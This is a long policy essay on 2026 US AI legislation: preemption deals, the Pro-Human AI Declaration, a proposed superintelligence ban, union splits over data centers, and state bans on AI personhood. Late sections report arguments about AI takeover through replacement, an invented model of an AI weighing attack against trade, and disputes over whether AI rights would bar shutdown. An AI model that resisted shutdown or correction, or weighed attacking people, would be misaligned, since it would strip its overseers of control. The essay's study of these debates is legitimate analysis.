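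The June draft may thus have failed as an exchange because it gave workers too little, not because it mentioned them. Climate policy offers some support for this, since climate packages gained most from benefits such as jobs and housing, while the draft mostly offered research and forecasts. But a larger program would have cost money, and Republican leaders who wanted light regulation might have liked it even less. Hawley wanted safety rules even without an override in return, so the example's Republican doesn't represent the whole party.

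The override attracted opponents, including safety groups that liked other parts of the draft, but it may also have been necessary to get Republican sponsors. Obernolte wanted national rules, and Thune and Cruz led Senate talks over the same trade. Ending debate in the Senate took 60 votes and Republicans held 53 seats, so even a bill with every Republican's support required seven more votes. A bill that most Republicans opposed could still reach 60, but it would need at least 13 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

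Splitting the bill hurt labor advocates in particular. A member of Congress who cared mainly about the layoff disclosures had a reason to bargain over the Great American AI Act, but not over the FRONTIER Act, which left them out. The disclosures would now have to pass on their own or as part of another bill. But the unions had already rejected the original package, so the sponsors lost little support by dropping the disclosures.

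The midterms changed the bargain again because Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January. All of these bills will lapse then, and sponsors will have to start over. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) shows that Democrats were already making plans by December 4. They had less reason to accept an override of state AI laws in the last weeks of the old Congress if they could write the first draft themselves in January. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so they could still trade away the states' power to regulate AI.

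## Jobs and superintelligence in one campaign

The Great American AI Act put safety and work into separate parts of one bill. A campaign that began the same year links them more closely by treating job loss and loss of human control as two results of companies replacing people with machines. Its main text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles published in March. Unions, churches, Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon have signed it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned one of its demands into a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Not all of the declaration's signers supported the bill.

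### Thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, organized the Declaration. In early January 2026, about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. According to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), participants wrote the Declaration over several workshops and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans.

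The Declaration has 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. Few of the principles mention the four concerns directly.

| Subject | Principles that mention it | What they call for |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1 | No development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Human control of AI in other forms | 5 | Human authority over AI, off-switches, outside review, no systems that copy or improve themselves |
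| Work | 1 | Democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work |
| Children | 3 | No exploitation of children's emotions, no stunting of their growth, criminal penalties for some executives |
| AI personhood | 1 | No legal personhood, and no systems designed so that they deserve it |
| Discrimination | 0 | – |

Most of the other principles are about companies' power and responsibilities. They oppose monopolies, bailouts and exemptions from oversight, and would make developers and deployers legally liable for defects. Some protect privacy, free speech and religious practice. One would require companies to test chatbots before release, as drug companies test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.

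The principles offer unions little. The preamble warns that AI will replace people in "most jobs", but no principle calls for retraining, notice of layoffs or a limit on replacing employees. None would clearly stop a company from replacing its entire call center staff with AI. A principle on shared prosperity calls for companies to spread the gains from AI broadly, but doesn't specify how.

None of the principles mentions race, sex or unequal treatment, though one asks for transparent and accountable AI, which might help people discover bias. Two of the signers, Encode and TechEquity, have campaigned against biased algorithms. The NAACP and the ACLU, which opposed the 2025 freeze on state AI laws, did not sign.

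The drafters may have left discrimination out to keep conservatives' support, but the text can't show that. The omission is typical of appeals to both parties. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a freeze also seem to have avoided the subject, and the message that did well with both liberals and conservatives in the summer's focus groups left it out.

### The signers and the poll

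The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Declaration, but the labor federation itself did not. Two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, also signed. Conservative and religious signers include Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Signers from the left include Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the economists David Autor and Daron Acemoğlu, who study automation.

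The list is less impressive than its length suggests, because it includes many small businesses with no obvious connection to AI policy and several organizations appear twice. Signing also commits a group to very little. The Project Liberty Institute added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need "elaboration" before they could become policy. A union and a conservative think tank would be most likely to disagree about those details.

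The Declaration's website also reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters recruited through web panels. In it, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 percent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. According to Hardin, 83 percent agreed with the statement "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and 77 percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through interactions that create emotional attachment or leverage.

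The website's summary doesn't name the poll's sponsor or polling firm, and it gives percentages without the questions asked. It also says Americans chose human control over speed "by 8 to 1", which could mean 80 percent against 10, or 48 against 6 with nearly half undecided. The two statements with known wording mention no drawbacks, and few people seem likely to object to either, so agreement with them is weak evidence of support for any particular law. None of these results is about jobs, so the poll doesn't show whether voters connect job loss with superintelligence as the preamble does.

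### How "replacement" joins the two fears

The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. When the Declaration came out, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", Dawn reports.

In the full argument, mass unemployment is an early stage of losing control. A system that can do every job can also do the jobs of managers, judges and generals. Companies and governments that keep slower humans in those jobs may lose to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to give those jobs to machines. People who no longer earn wages or make decisions then have little left to bargain with, and the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, no longer depend on their cooperation.

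Signers can also join for different reasons because "replacement" can refer to different concerns. A union can apply the word to layoffs, and a safety researcher can apply it to the loss of human control. A pastor may think of a teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend.

But job loss and loss of control can occur separately. An employer can replace a thousand clerks with software that works exactly as intended, and an AI agent could cause a disaster while unemployment is low. Campaigners can use one word for both fears, but legislators still have to write separate rules for them. A ban on superintelligence would not help a translator who loses work to an existing model, and a rule on layoff notices would not stop an agent from hacking a power company.

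### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors point to recent cases of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. They also argue that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, but have done little to follow through.

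The bill has five main parts:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, define this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.
- A ban on systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons among them.
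- A pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
- Prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the bans or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
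- A national policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention jobs or discrimination, although both sponsors campaign on jobs. Twelve days after announcing the bill, Sanders warned an audience in Washington that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs". Earlier in the year, Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists", arguing that AI was making millions of Americans "poorer, less safe and less free" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In June, Sanders put his plan for sharing AI's profits in a different bill, which would create a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. So the two men combine these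 causes in their speeches but mostly put them in separate bills.

Another of Sanders's bills does combine them. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that protects working families, civil rights and the future of humanity from harmful AI products. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites supporting statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies and had each expressed some willingness to slow down.

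### Arguments over the ban

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

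Critics who take the danger seriously objected that the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and can imagine a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry also rejected a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

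Sanders answers this objection by comparing the problem to nuclear arms control, on which Ronald Reagan negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports his call for a treaty with China better than it supports his bill, because Reagan's treaty bound both countries, while the bill's pause would start immediately in the United States.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticizes the bill's drafting. Schlangen points out that one precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate such research. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw existing models, and anyone who developed, possessed or funded one could be breaking the law. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations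 as well as intentional ones.

A supporter could reply that the sponsors mean to cover today's most capable models, which they consider already out of control. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill much more than a precaution against future machines. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Smaller systems with none of the listed traits would stay legal, but the models companies now rely on most would not, if Schlangen reads the text correctly.

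### Did conservative signers back it?

The Future of Life Institute brought the two sides together again on September 15 at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that they agreed about the power of technology companies but not about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home.

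They also disagreed about how to proceed. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down and called for executive action instead, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). That would leave the decision to President Trump, whom Sanders had just accused of "truly embarrassing" ignorance about AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause the day after the assembly.

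News reports on the bill's introduction name no conservative signer of the Declaration who endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who signed as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, came closest to supporting it. According to Roll Call, he said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but preferred "a more measured approach".

A person can consistently sign the Declaration and oppose the bill. The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the Declaration would lift its prohibition once the public wanted superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The Declaration also doesn't mention a new cabinet department or a pause on all models above a certain size. A conservative who dislikes large federal agencies could accept all 33 of the Declaration's principles and still vote against the bill.

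Casar seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) and thought it might win some Republican support. The Declaration opposes systems designed to improve themselves without human involvement, so Bannon and other conservative signers would find it harder to reject such a bill on principle.

Public Citizen, another signer, instead joined other nonprofits on November 12 in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A consumer group is thus using talk of extinction as evidence about a product. Unlike a bill, a lawsuit needs no Republican cosponsors,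 but the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that developing models executives have described as dangerous is an unlawful business practice.

### Building data centers or limiting them

Many unions share the fear of replacement expressed in the Declaration. In April 2026, leaders of some of the country's largest unions joined Sanders at a press conference against "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". But the AFL-CIO also includes the unions whose members build data centers.

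A week after the Declaration appeared, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the partnership's aims as union jobs on construction projects and more apprenticeships. According to Fortune (2026), by May the building trades had become political allies of the technology companies and were repeating the argument that the United States is in a race with China.

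Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that AI companies and unions formed a group in September to work with governments on standards for data centers. The group supports some regulation, but rules that let construction continue serve its members much better than a moratorium would.

These workers benefit immediately. In E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, a leader of Virginia's building trades says data centers have brought some of the best opportunities for union workers since the mid-1990s. He asks "what can we build?" if lawmakers give in to public pressure.

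Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) contrasts some union members' work building data centers with other AFL-CIO members' fear that AI will one day take their jobs. Electricians are already earning money from data centers, while office workers don't yet know whether the models running there will replace them. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) described the same conflict in late October. After the midterms, the labor organizer Stephen Lerner argued that unions had to choose a side in an essay that Portside republished as *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

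Because of this conflict, a campaign about jobs would lose some support by adding the data center moratorium. The moratorium would stop construction work right away to prevent job losses that may come later and affect other people. A pause on advanced AI would probably reduce demand for new data centers too, though less directly. Yet opposition to data centers is one of the few causes that Sanders and Bannon already share, and local voters have strongly supported it. The issue therefore helps an alliance between left and right but divides the labor movement. The Declaration does not mention data centers, which avoids the problem.

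### What people believe about winners and losers

Public support for a campaign about replacement may depend on whom people expect AI to hurt. In a survey, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what they thought AI would do to consumers, and whether it would replace workers' skills or complement them. For example, one person may expect AI to help nurses with paperwork, while another may expect it to make hospitals hire fewer nurses.

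The researchers then grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. A significant share saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People with these beliefs tended to prefer policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt to it. The beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines, which the researchers conclude politicians could easily exploit.

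If that is right, people who fear replacement may find a pause more attractive than retraining. The work provisions in the Great American AI Act mostly offered education and forecasts to help workers adapt, so those provisions may have appealed least to the people most worried about jobs. But a survey like this can't show that beliefs about AI cause policy preferences. Distrust of large companies, for example, might lead someone both to expect AI to hurt workers and to want to slow it down.

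The partisan division can be reconciled with the Pew survey, in which Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, if the parties' voters worry for different reasons. Republicans might think first of children or China, and Democrats of layoffs. If so, a campaign that stresses job loss could divide the parties more than a general appeal for human control would, even though unions and conservatives have signed the same text about replacement.

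### Shared principles and shared action

By early December, the Declaration's signers had won no recorded vote in Congress on its main demands. The bill closest to its principle on superintelligence had come from two progressives, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even after Democrats take over in January, a similar bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate.

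Some bills with sponsors from both parties resemble parts of the Declaration. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill matches its principle on off-switches, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create outside oversight. These similarities don't show that the Declaration led to the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs about five months before the Declaration came out, and California legislators had debated a shutdown requirement in 2024.

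The clearest spending came from the Future of Life Institute, which planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, about a tenth of what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. This was the institute's own campaign, without contributions from unions or churches. Unions have made more progress on their own bills, such as California's law on using software to fire workers.

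Unlike the groups that defeated the 2025 freeze, the Declaration's signers need to agree on what a law should contain. They have not yet decided whether to ban superintelligence permanently, whether to act through Congress or the president, or how to deal with China. Casar's narrower bill would avoid the first dispute if it left out the permanent ban, but he would still have to persuade Republicans that American companies should stop while Chinese ones might not.

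## AI sentience: personhood bans and their allies

The Declaration's principle against AI personhood repeats a rule that was already law in several states. Sponsors of such laws have talked about who pays when AI causes harm, and about crime, marriage and God, but have seldom dwelt on whether a machine can feel. Personhood bans have therefore drawn support from conservative Christians, left-wing critics of corporations and people worried about losing control of AI. Most arguments for protecting AI systems come from philosophers, legal scholars and a few small organizations, and have had little success with legislators.

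### Sentience, moral standing and legal personhood

Sentience, the capacity to feel, differs from both moral standing and legal personhood. A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, a definition that *AI and Consciousness* (2026) takes from the philosophers Jaworska and Tannenbaum. Legal personhood is the ability to bear rights and obligations in a legal system, as Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, explains for the Future of Life Institute. A legal person can own property, sue and owe taxes. An entity can have one of these without the others:

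| | Can it feel? | Does it matter for its own sake? | Is it a legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse | Almost certainly | To some degree, most people think | No |
| Company | No | No | Yes |
| New Zealand's Whanganui River | No | Disputed | Yes, since 2017 |
| Chatbot | Disputed | Disputed | No |

*The Rights Monster*, a paper against AI personhood by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes two routes to legal personhood (Hoel and Aguirre 2026). A natural person has rights because of what it is, while a juristic person, such as a company, has them because the arrangement is useful. Legal tradition traces the second idea to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights as a fictional person, but not the same kind of rights as a human being, because it had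 no soul.

Sentience matters for the first route but not for the second. When President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, he didn't need to show that they would feel anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate to solve practical problems. On that view, a legislature could let people sue an AI agent directly without giving the agent the right to own land or speak freely.

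Legislators who want to close both routes have a reason to address sentience and personhood in the same bill. A legislature can decide how courts treat AI systems, but not whether those systems are sentient.

### From rivers to chatbots

AI was probably an afterthought in the first bans. Idaho's 2022 law is a single sentence that denies personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota added a similar list to its definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law, which Republican Representative Walt Brooks sponsored, also names bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The lists suggest that these laws were mainly a response to environmental campaigners, who had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, including Utah's shrinking Great Salt Lake. But *Tool or Colleague?* points out that arguments for AI rights follow the same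 pattern as earlier claims for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees. A legislator who rejects one of these claims may therefore want to rule out all of them.

Republican Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced Ohio's House Bill 469, which covers only AI, in September 2025. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* describes it as the latest of several personhood measures that year. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and deny them personhood. They could not marry, own property or serve as a company's director or manager.

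The rest of the bill covers safety and liability. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect human welfare, and report incidents that cause death or serious injury. They could not escape liability by calling a system "aligned". An owner or user would be responsible for harm even if someone had misused the AI, while developers would be liable only for defects or negligence. But the definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates or operates a system, so a company that builds and runs a chatbot would seem to fall under both rules.

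Claggett proposed the bill partly so that courts would find "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He also insisted that people are made in the image of God and are fundamentally different from machines. Fox News reports that he wanted to keep humans firmly in control of machines. His case for the bill thus combined concerns about liability, religion and loss of control, and the bill's ban on AI marriage added a concern about family life.

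The hearings in October and November 2025 drew little opposition to the ban itself. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists six witnesses, of whom only TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, opposed the bill. TechNet objected that the definition of AI could cover almost any software and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because it would stop a company from blaming its AI agent for harm the company caused. He also defended the marriage clause because a spouse can make medical and financial decisions.

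Claggett chaired the committee that heard his bill, but the bill had not left the committee by April 2026, according to Ohio House's *House Bill 469*. Unlike the bans that passed in Idaho and Utah, Ohio's bill would put duties on companies. Those duties gave TechNet a reason to oppose the bill, even though nobody at the hearings had attacked its ban on personhood. But Claggett had also promised amendments, so the delay may have other causes.

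In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky, announced legislation to confirm that AI can't count as a person or be used to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The aim is to hold people responsible when they use AI to commit crimes, according to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. A person who uses software to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud, so the bill may change little in simple cases. It is harder to say who is guilty when an AI agent does something its owner neither intended nor foresaw, because most serious crimes require intent and a personhood ban doesn't establish that anyone had it.

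| State | Sponsor or legislature | What the measure covers | Main concern behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Republican legislature | Personhood for AI, animals and nature | Probably rights for nature | Law |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Republican legislature | The same | Probably rights for nature | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | Republican sponsor | The same, with a longer list | Probably rights for nature | Law |
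| Ohio, 2025 | Republican sponsor | AI sentience, personhood, marriage, property and company posts | Liability, religion and human control | In committee in April 2026 |
| Kentucky, 2026 | Democratic sponsor | AI personhood and criminal liability | Criminal responsibility | Announced in September |

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly ban AI personhood. The Kentucky proposal is some evidence against the idea that opposition to AI personhood will become a Republican position, although Republican legislatures passed all three older laws in the table.

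### Allies with different reasons

Religious conservatives object to AI personhood on principle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) argues that American law traditionally reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. Ehrett still expects pressure to recognize some form of AI personhood, because judges reason by analogy and corporations already have many rights.

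Left-wing critics cite the same corporate rights and reach the same conclusion. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that technology investors now want to do the same with robots. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* predicts that companies will use public confusion about human-seeming AI to demand "AI rights" and strengthen their power.

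Researchers on AI's present harms have made a related argument. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) calls robot rights a "smoke screen" that could protect companies from accountability for harm their systems already do. This resembles the distraction hypothesis, with sentience rather than extinction as the distraction. Many AI safety advocates also oppose AI personhood, so denying it is one of the few policies on which the ethics and safety camps largely agree.

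Most of these allies share the liability argument. Brakel warns that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when things go wrong. Supporters of personhood see this separate liability as an advantage, because an AI entity with its own assets could pay for harm that no human intended. Which side is right depends on whether the law would make such an entity hold enough money or insurance to pay its victims.

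In two prominent lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, however, AI companies defended themselves without claiming that a chatbot was a person. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Character.AI claimed users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words, and that product-liability law didn't apply because it was offering a service. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025. OpenAI later made a free-speech argument too, and also blamed the boy who died for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. A law that only banned AI personhood would not have affected these defenses, because they rest on the rights of users and companies.

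### Chatbots that say they are alive

Laws on companion chatbots deal with sentience more directly. In 2025, New York required chatbot operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law to protect minors, which takes effect on January 1 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

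New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. With users under 18, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions. It also may not offer personal opinions, imply that it has a relationship with the child, or deceive the child about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The list also includes flattery, sexual content, and encouragement of self-harm or secrecy. Operators have to check ages before they give adults any of these features, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. The rules also cover general-purpose chatbots, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

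The law treats it as settled that AI is not sentient. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it has feelings and it answers that nobody knows for sure, New York's attorney general could call that answer deceptive, even though many philosophers would consider it honest. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI rules, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

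This measure's focus on child safety brought it far more support than the Ohio bill got from its focus on liability. Fourteen senators, including three Republicans, introduced it, and the Assembly passed it unanimously. More than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed it, according to Tech Oversight Project (2026). Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited the suicide of Adam Raine, whose family blames ChatGPT. Business groups opposed it, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) quotes one predicting that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

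Legislators could support the New York law without any view on AI rights, since its purpose is to stop companies from misleading children. Similar rules may spread, because legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The tracker has a separate column for rules on humanized or emotional systems.

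### Would rights make AI more dangerous?

Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any right for AI would lead toward a "rights monster" that takes power from humans. In a summary of the paper, Hoel explains that a right is freedom from someone else's control, so giving AI rights means giving up some control over it (Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*). Companies already have many of a person's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI in sole charge of a company could therefore use those rights without any legislature voting to make it a person, and then lobby for more. Hoel thinks this could begin in 2027 because of proposals in Delaware to allow AI-run companies.

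Brakel warns that an AI system with the right to vote could outvote a town of 10,000 voters by making 10,001 copies of itself. Brakel also worries that AI systems with free speech rights could flood public debate at almost no cost and sue to overturn even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that small rights lead to large ones. Companies have had legal personhood since at least 1602, when the Dutch East India Company received it. They have gained other rights since then but still can't vote. Hoel adds that people see AI as human far more easily than they do a company, and that an AI can argue for its own rights.

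If Hoel is right about companies, the early bans have a gap. Idaho denies personhood to AI, but an AI could still run a company, which is a legal person. Ohio's bill would close that gap by barring AI from management, but it might not work against a company formed in Delaware, because states usually let a company's home state decide how it is run.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, connect the two concerns in the opposite way, arguing that AI rights would make people safer. They expect companies to build systems with human-level abilities and goals that people don't share, which would put AIs and people in competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. They think existing law makes this worse because an AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract gains nothing lasting from cooperating with people, who can shut it down whenever they like. They propose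 basic private-law rights, such as making contracts and holding property, and consider these a prerequisite for any further regulation of such systems.

An invented example shows the logic. Suppose an AI gains 1 from each year of peaceful trade, while a successful attack would gain it 10 once and end all trade. If p is the chance each year that trade continues into the next, the expected value of trading is

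1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

which is more than 10 if p is above 0.9. Without property rights the AI can't keep what it earns, so trade is worth nothing to it and attack pays better whatever p is. But if the AI could gain 1,000 by attacking, p would have to be above 0.999. Rights would therefore do the most to keep peace with systems too weak to gain much from a fight, and property might help those systems grow stronger.

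Another dispute is whether AI rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name four prominent people who fear they would: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Alexander and Simon answer that American law constantly balances rights against each other. They argue that even if an AI had a right to continued existence, the law would allow people to suspend it while keeping its data, as long as someone regularly reviewed whether the suspension was still necessary. Permanent deletion, in their view, would be harder to justify.

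Their argument is about what courts should do under existing principles, and it is less reassuring about what courts would do in an emergency. If an AI agent were attacking a power grid, there would be no time for a hearing before shutting it down, so any review would have to come afterwards.

Safety work could still wrong an AI that can suffer. In a 2025 article, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleague Toni Sims note that safety researchers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, monitor them, retrain them and shut them down, and that each of these would raise serious ethical questions if done to a person or an animal. They conclude that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension, and recommend looking for measures that serve both.

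As one such measure, Hoel and Aguirre want companies to use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that people can deny rights to AI without wronging anyone. This would avoid the tension if engineers knew which designs can't be conscious, but scientists disagree about what produces consciousness.

### The case for legal protection

The moral argument for protection doesn't require certainty that any AI is sentient. Sebo and Long, whose work *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarizes, argue that people should accept a duty to consider the interests of some AI systems by 2030 because there will be a non-negligible chance that those systems are conscious. If a system had a 1 percent chance of being able to suffer and a million copies were running, the expected number of suffering beings would be 10,000. Hoel and Brakel cite the ease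 of copying AI as an argument against rights, but it also increases the potential harm of being wrong about sentience.

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* that people may sacrifice real human interests if they give full rights to systems that feel nothing, but may commit terrible wrongs on a huge scale if they deny rights to systems that are moral persons. This dilemma is a reason to be cautious about building systems whose moral status is unclear, as well as to think about their rights.

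Supporters also appeal to history. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, argues that gaining legal rights improved the lives of previously excluded groups of people and would probably do the same for other sentient beings. The United Foundation for AI Rights has compared personhood bans to laws that denied women the vote. Brakel accepts that the history of personhood is largely one of moral progress, but thinks the comparison makes a company's interest in avoiding blame look like a civil rights cause. This objection may be right about companies, but it doesn't address the concern that an AI system is suffering.

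Some advocates put human interests first. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, which draws on Salib and Goldstein, describes AI rights as one way to keep humans secure.

Legal protection doesn't require personhood. States punish cruelty to dogs, which are not legal persons, and could in principle punish cruelty to AI systems too. Idaho's and Utah's personhood bans would allow such a law. Ohio's bill would declare AI nonsentient "for all purposes", which would contradict such a law unless a later legislature changed the declaration. People who care about AI welfare therefore have much more reason to oppose Ohio's bill than Idaho's law.

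### What the public thinks

The most detailed figures come from the Sentience Institute, which has surveyed Americans about sentient AI since 2021. It found that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023. Brakel reports the personhood results from a June 2026 poll on AI of 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square.

| Year | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Some AI systems are already sentient | 20% |
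| 2023 | ChatGPT is sentient | 10% |
| 2023 | Sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect" | 71% |
| 2023 | Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 38% |
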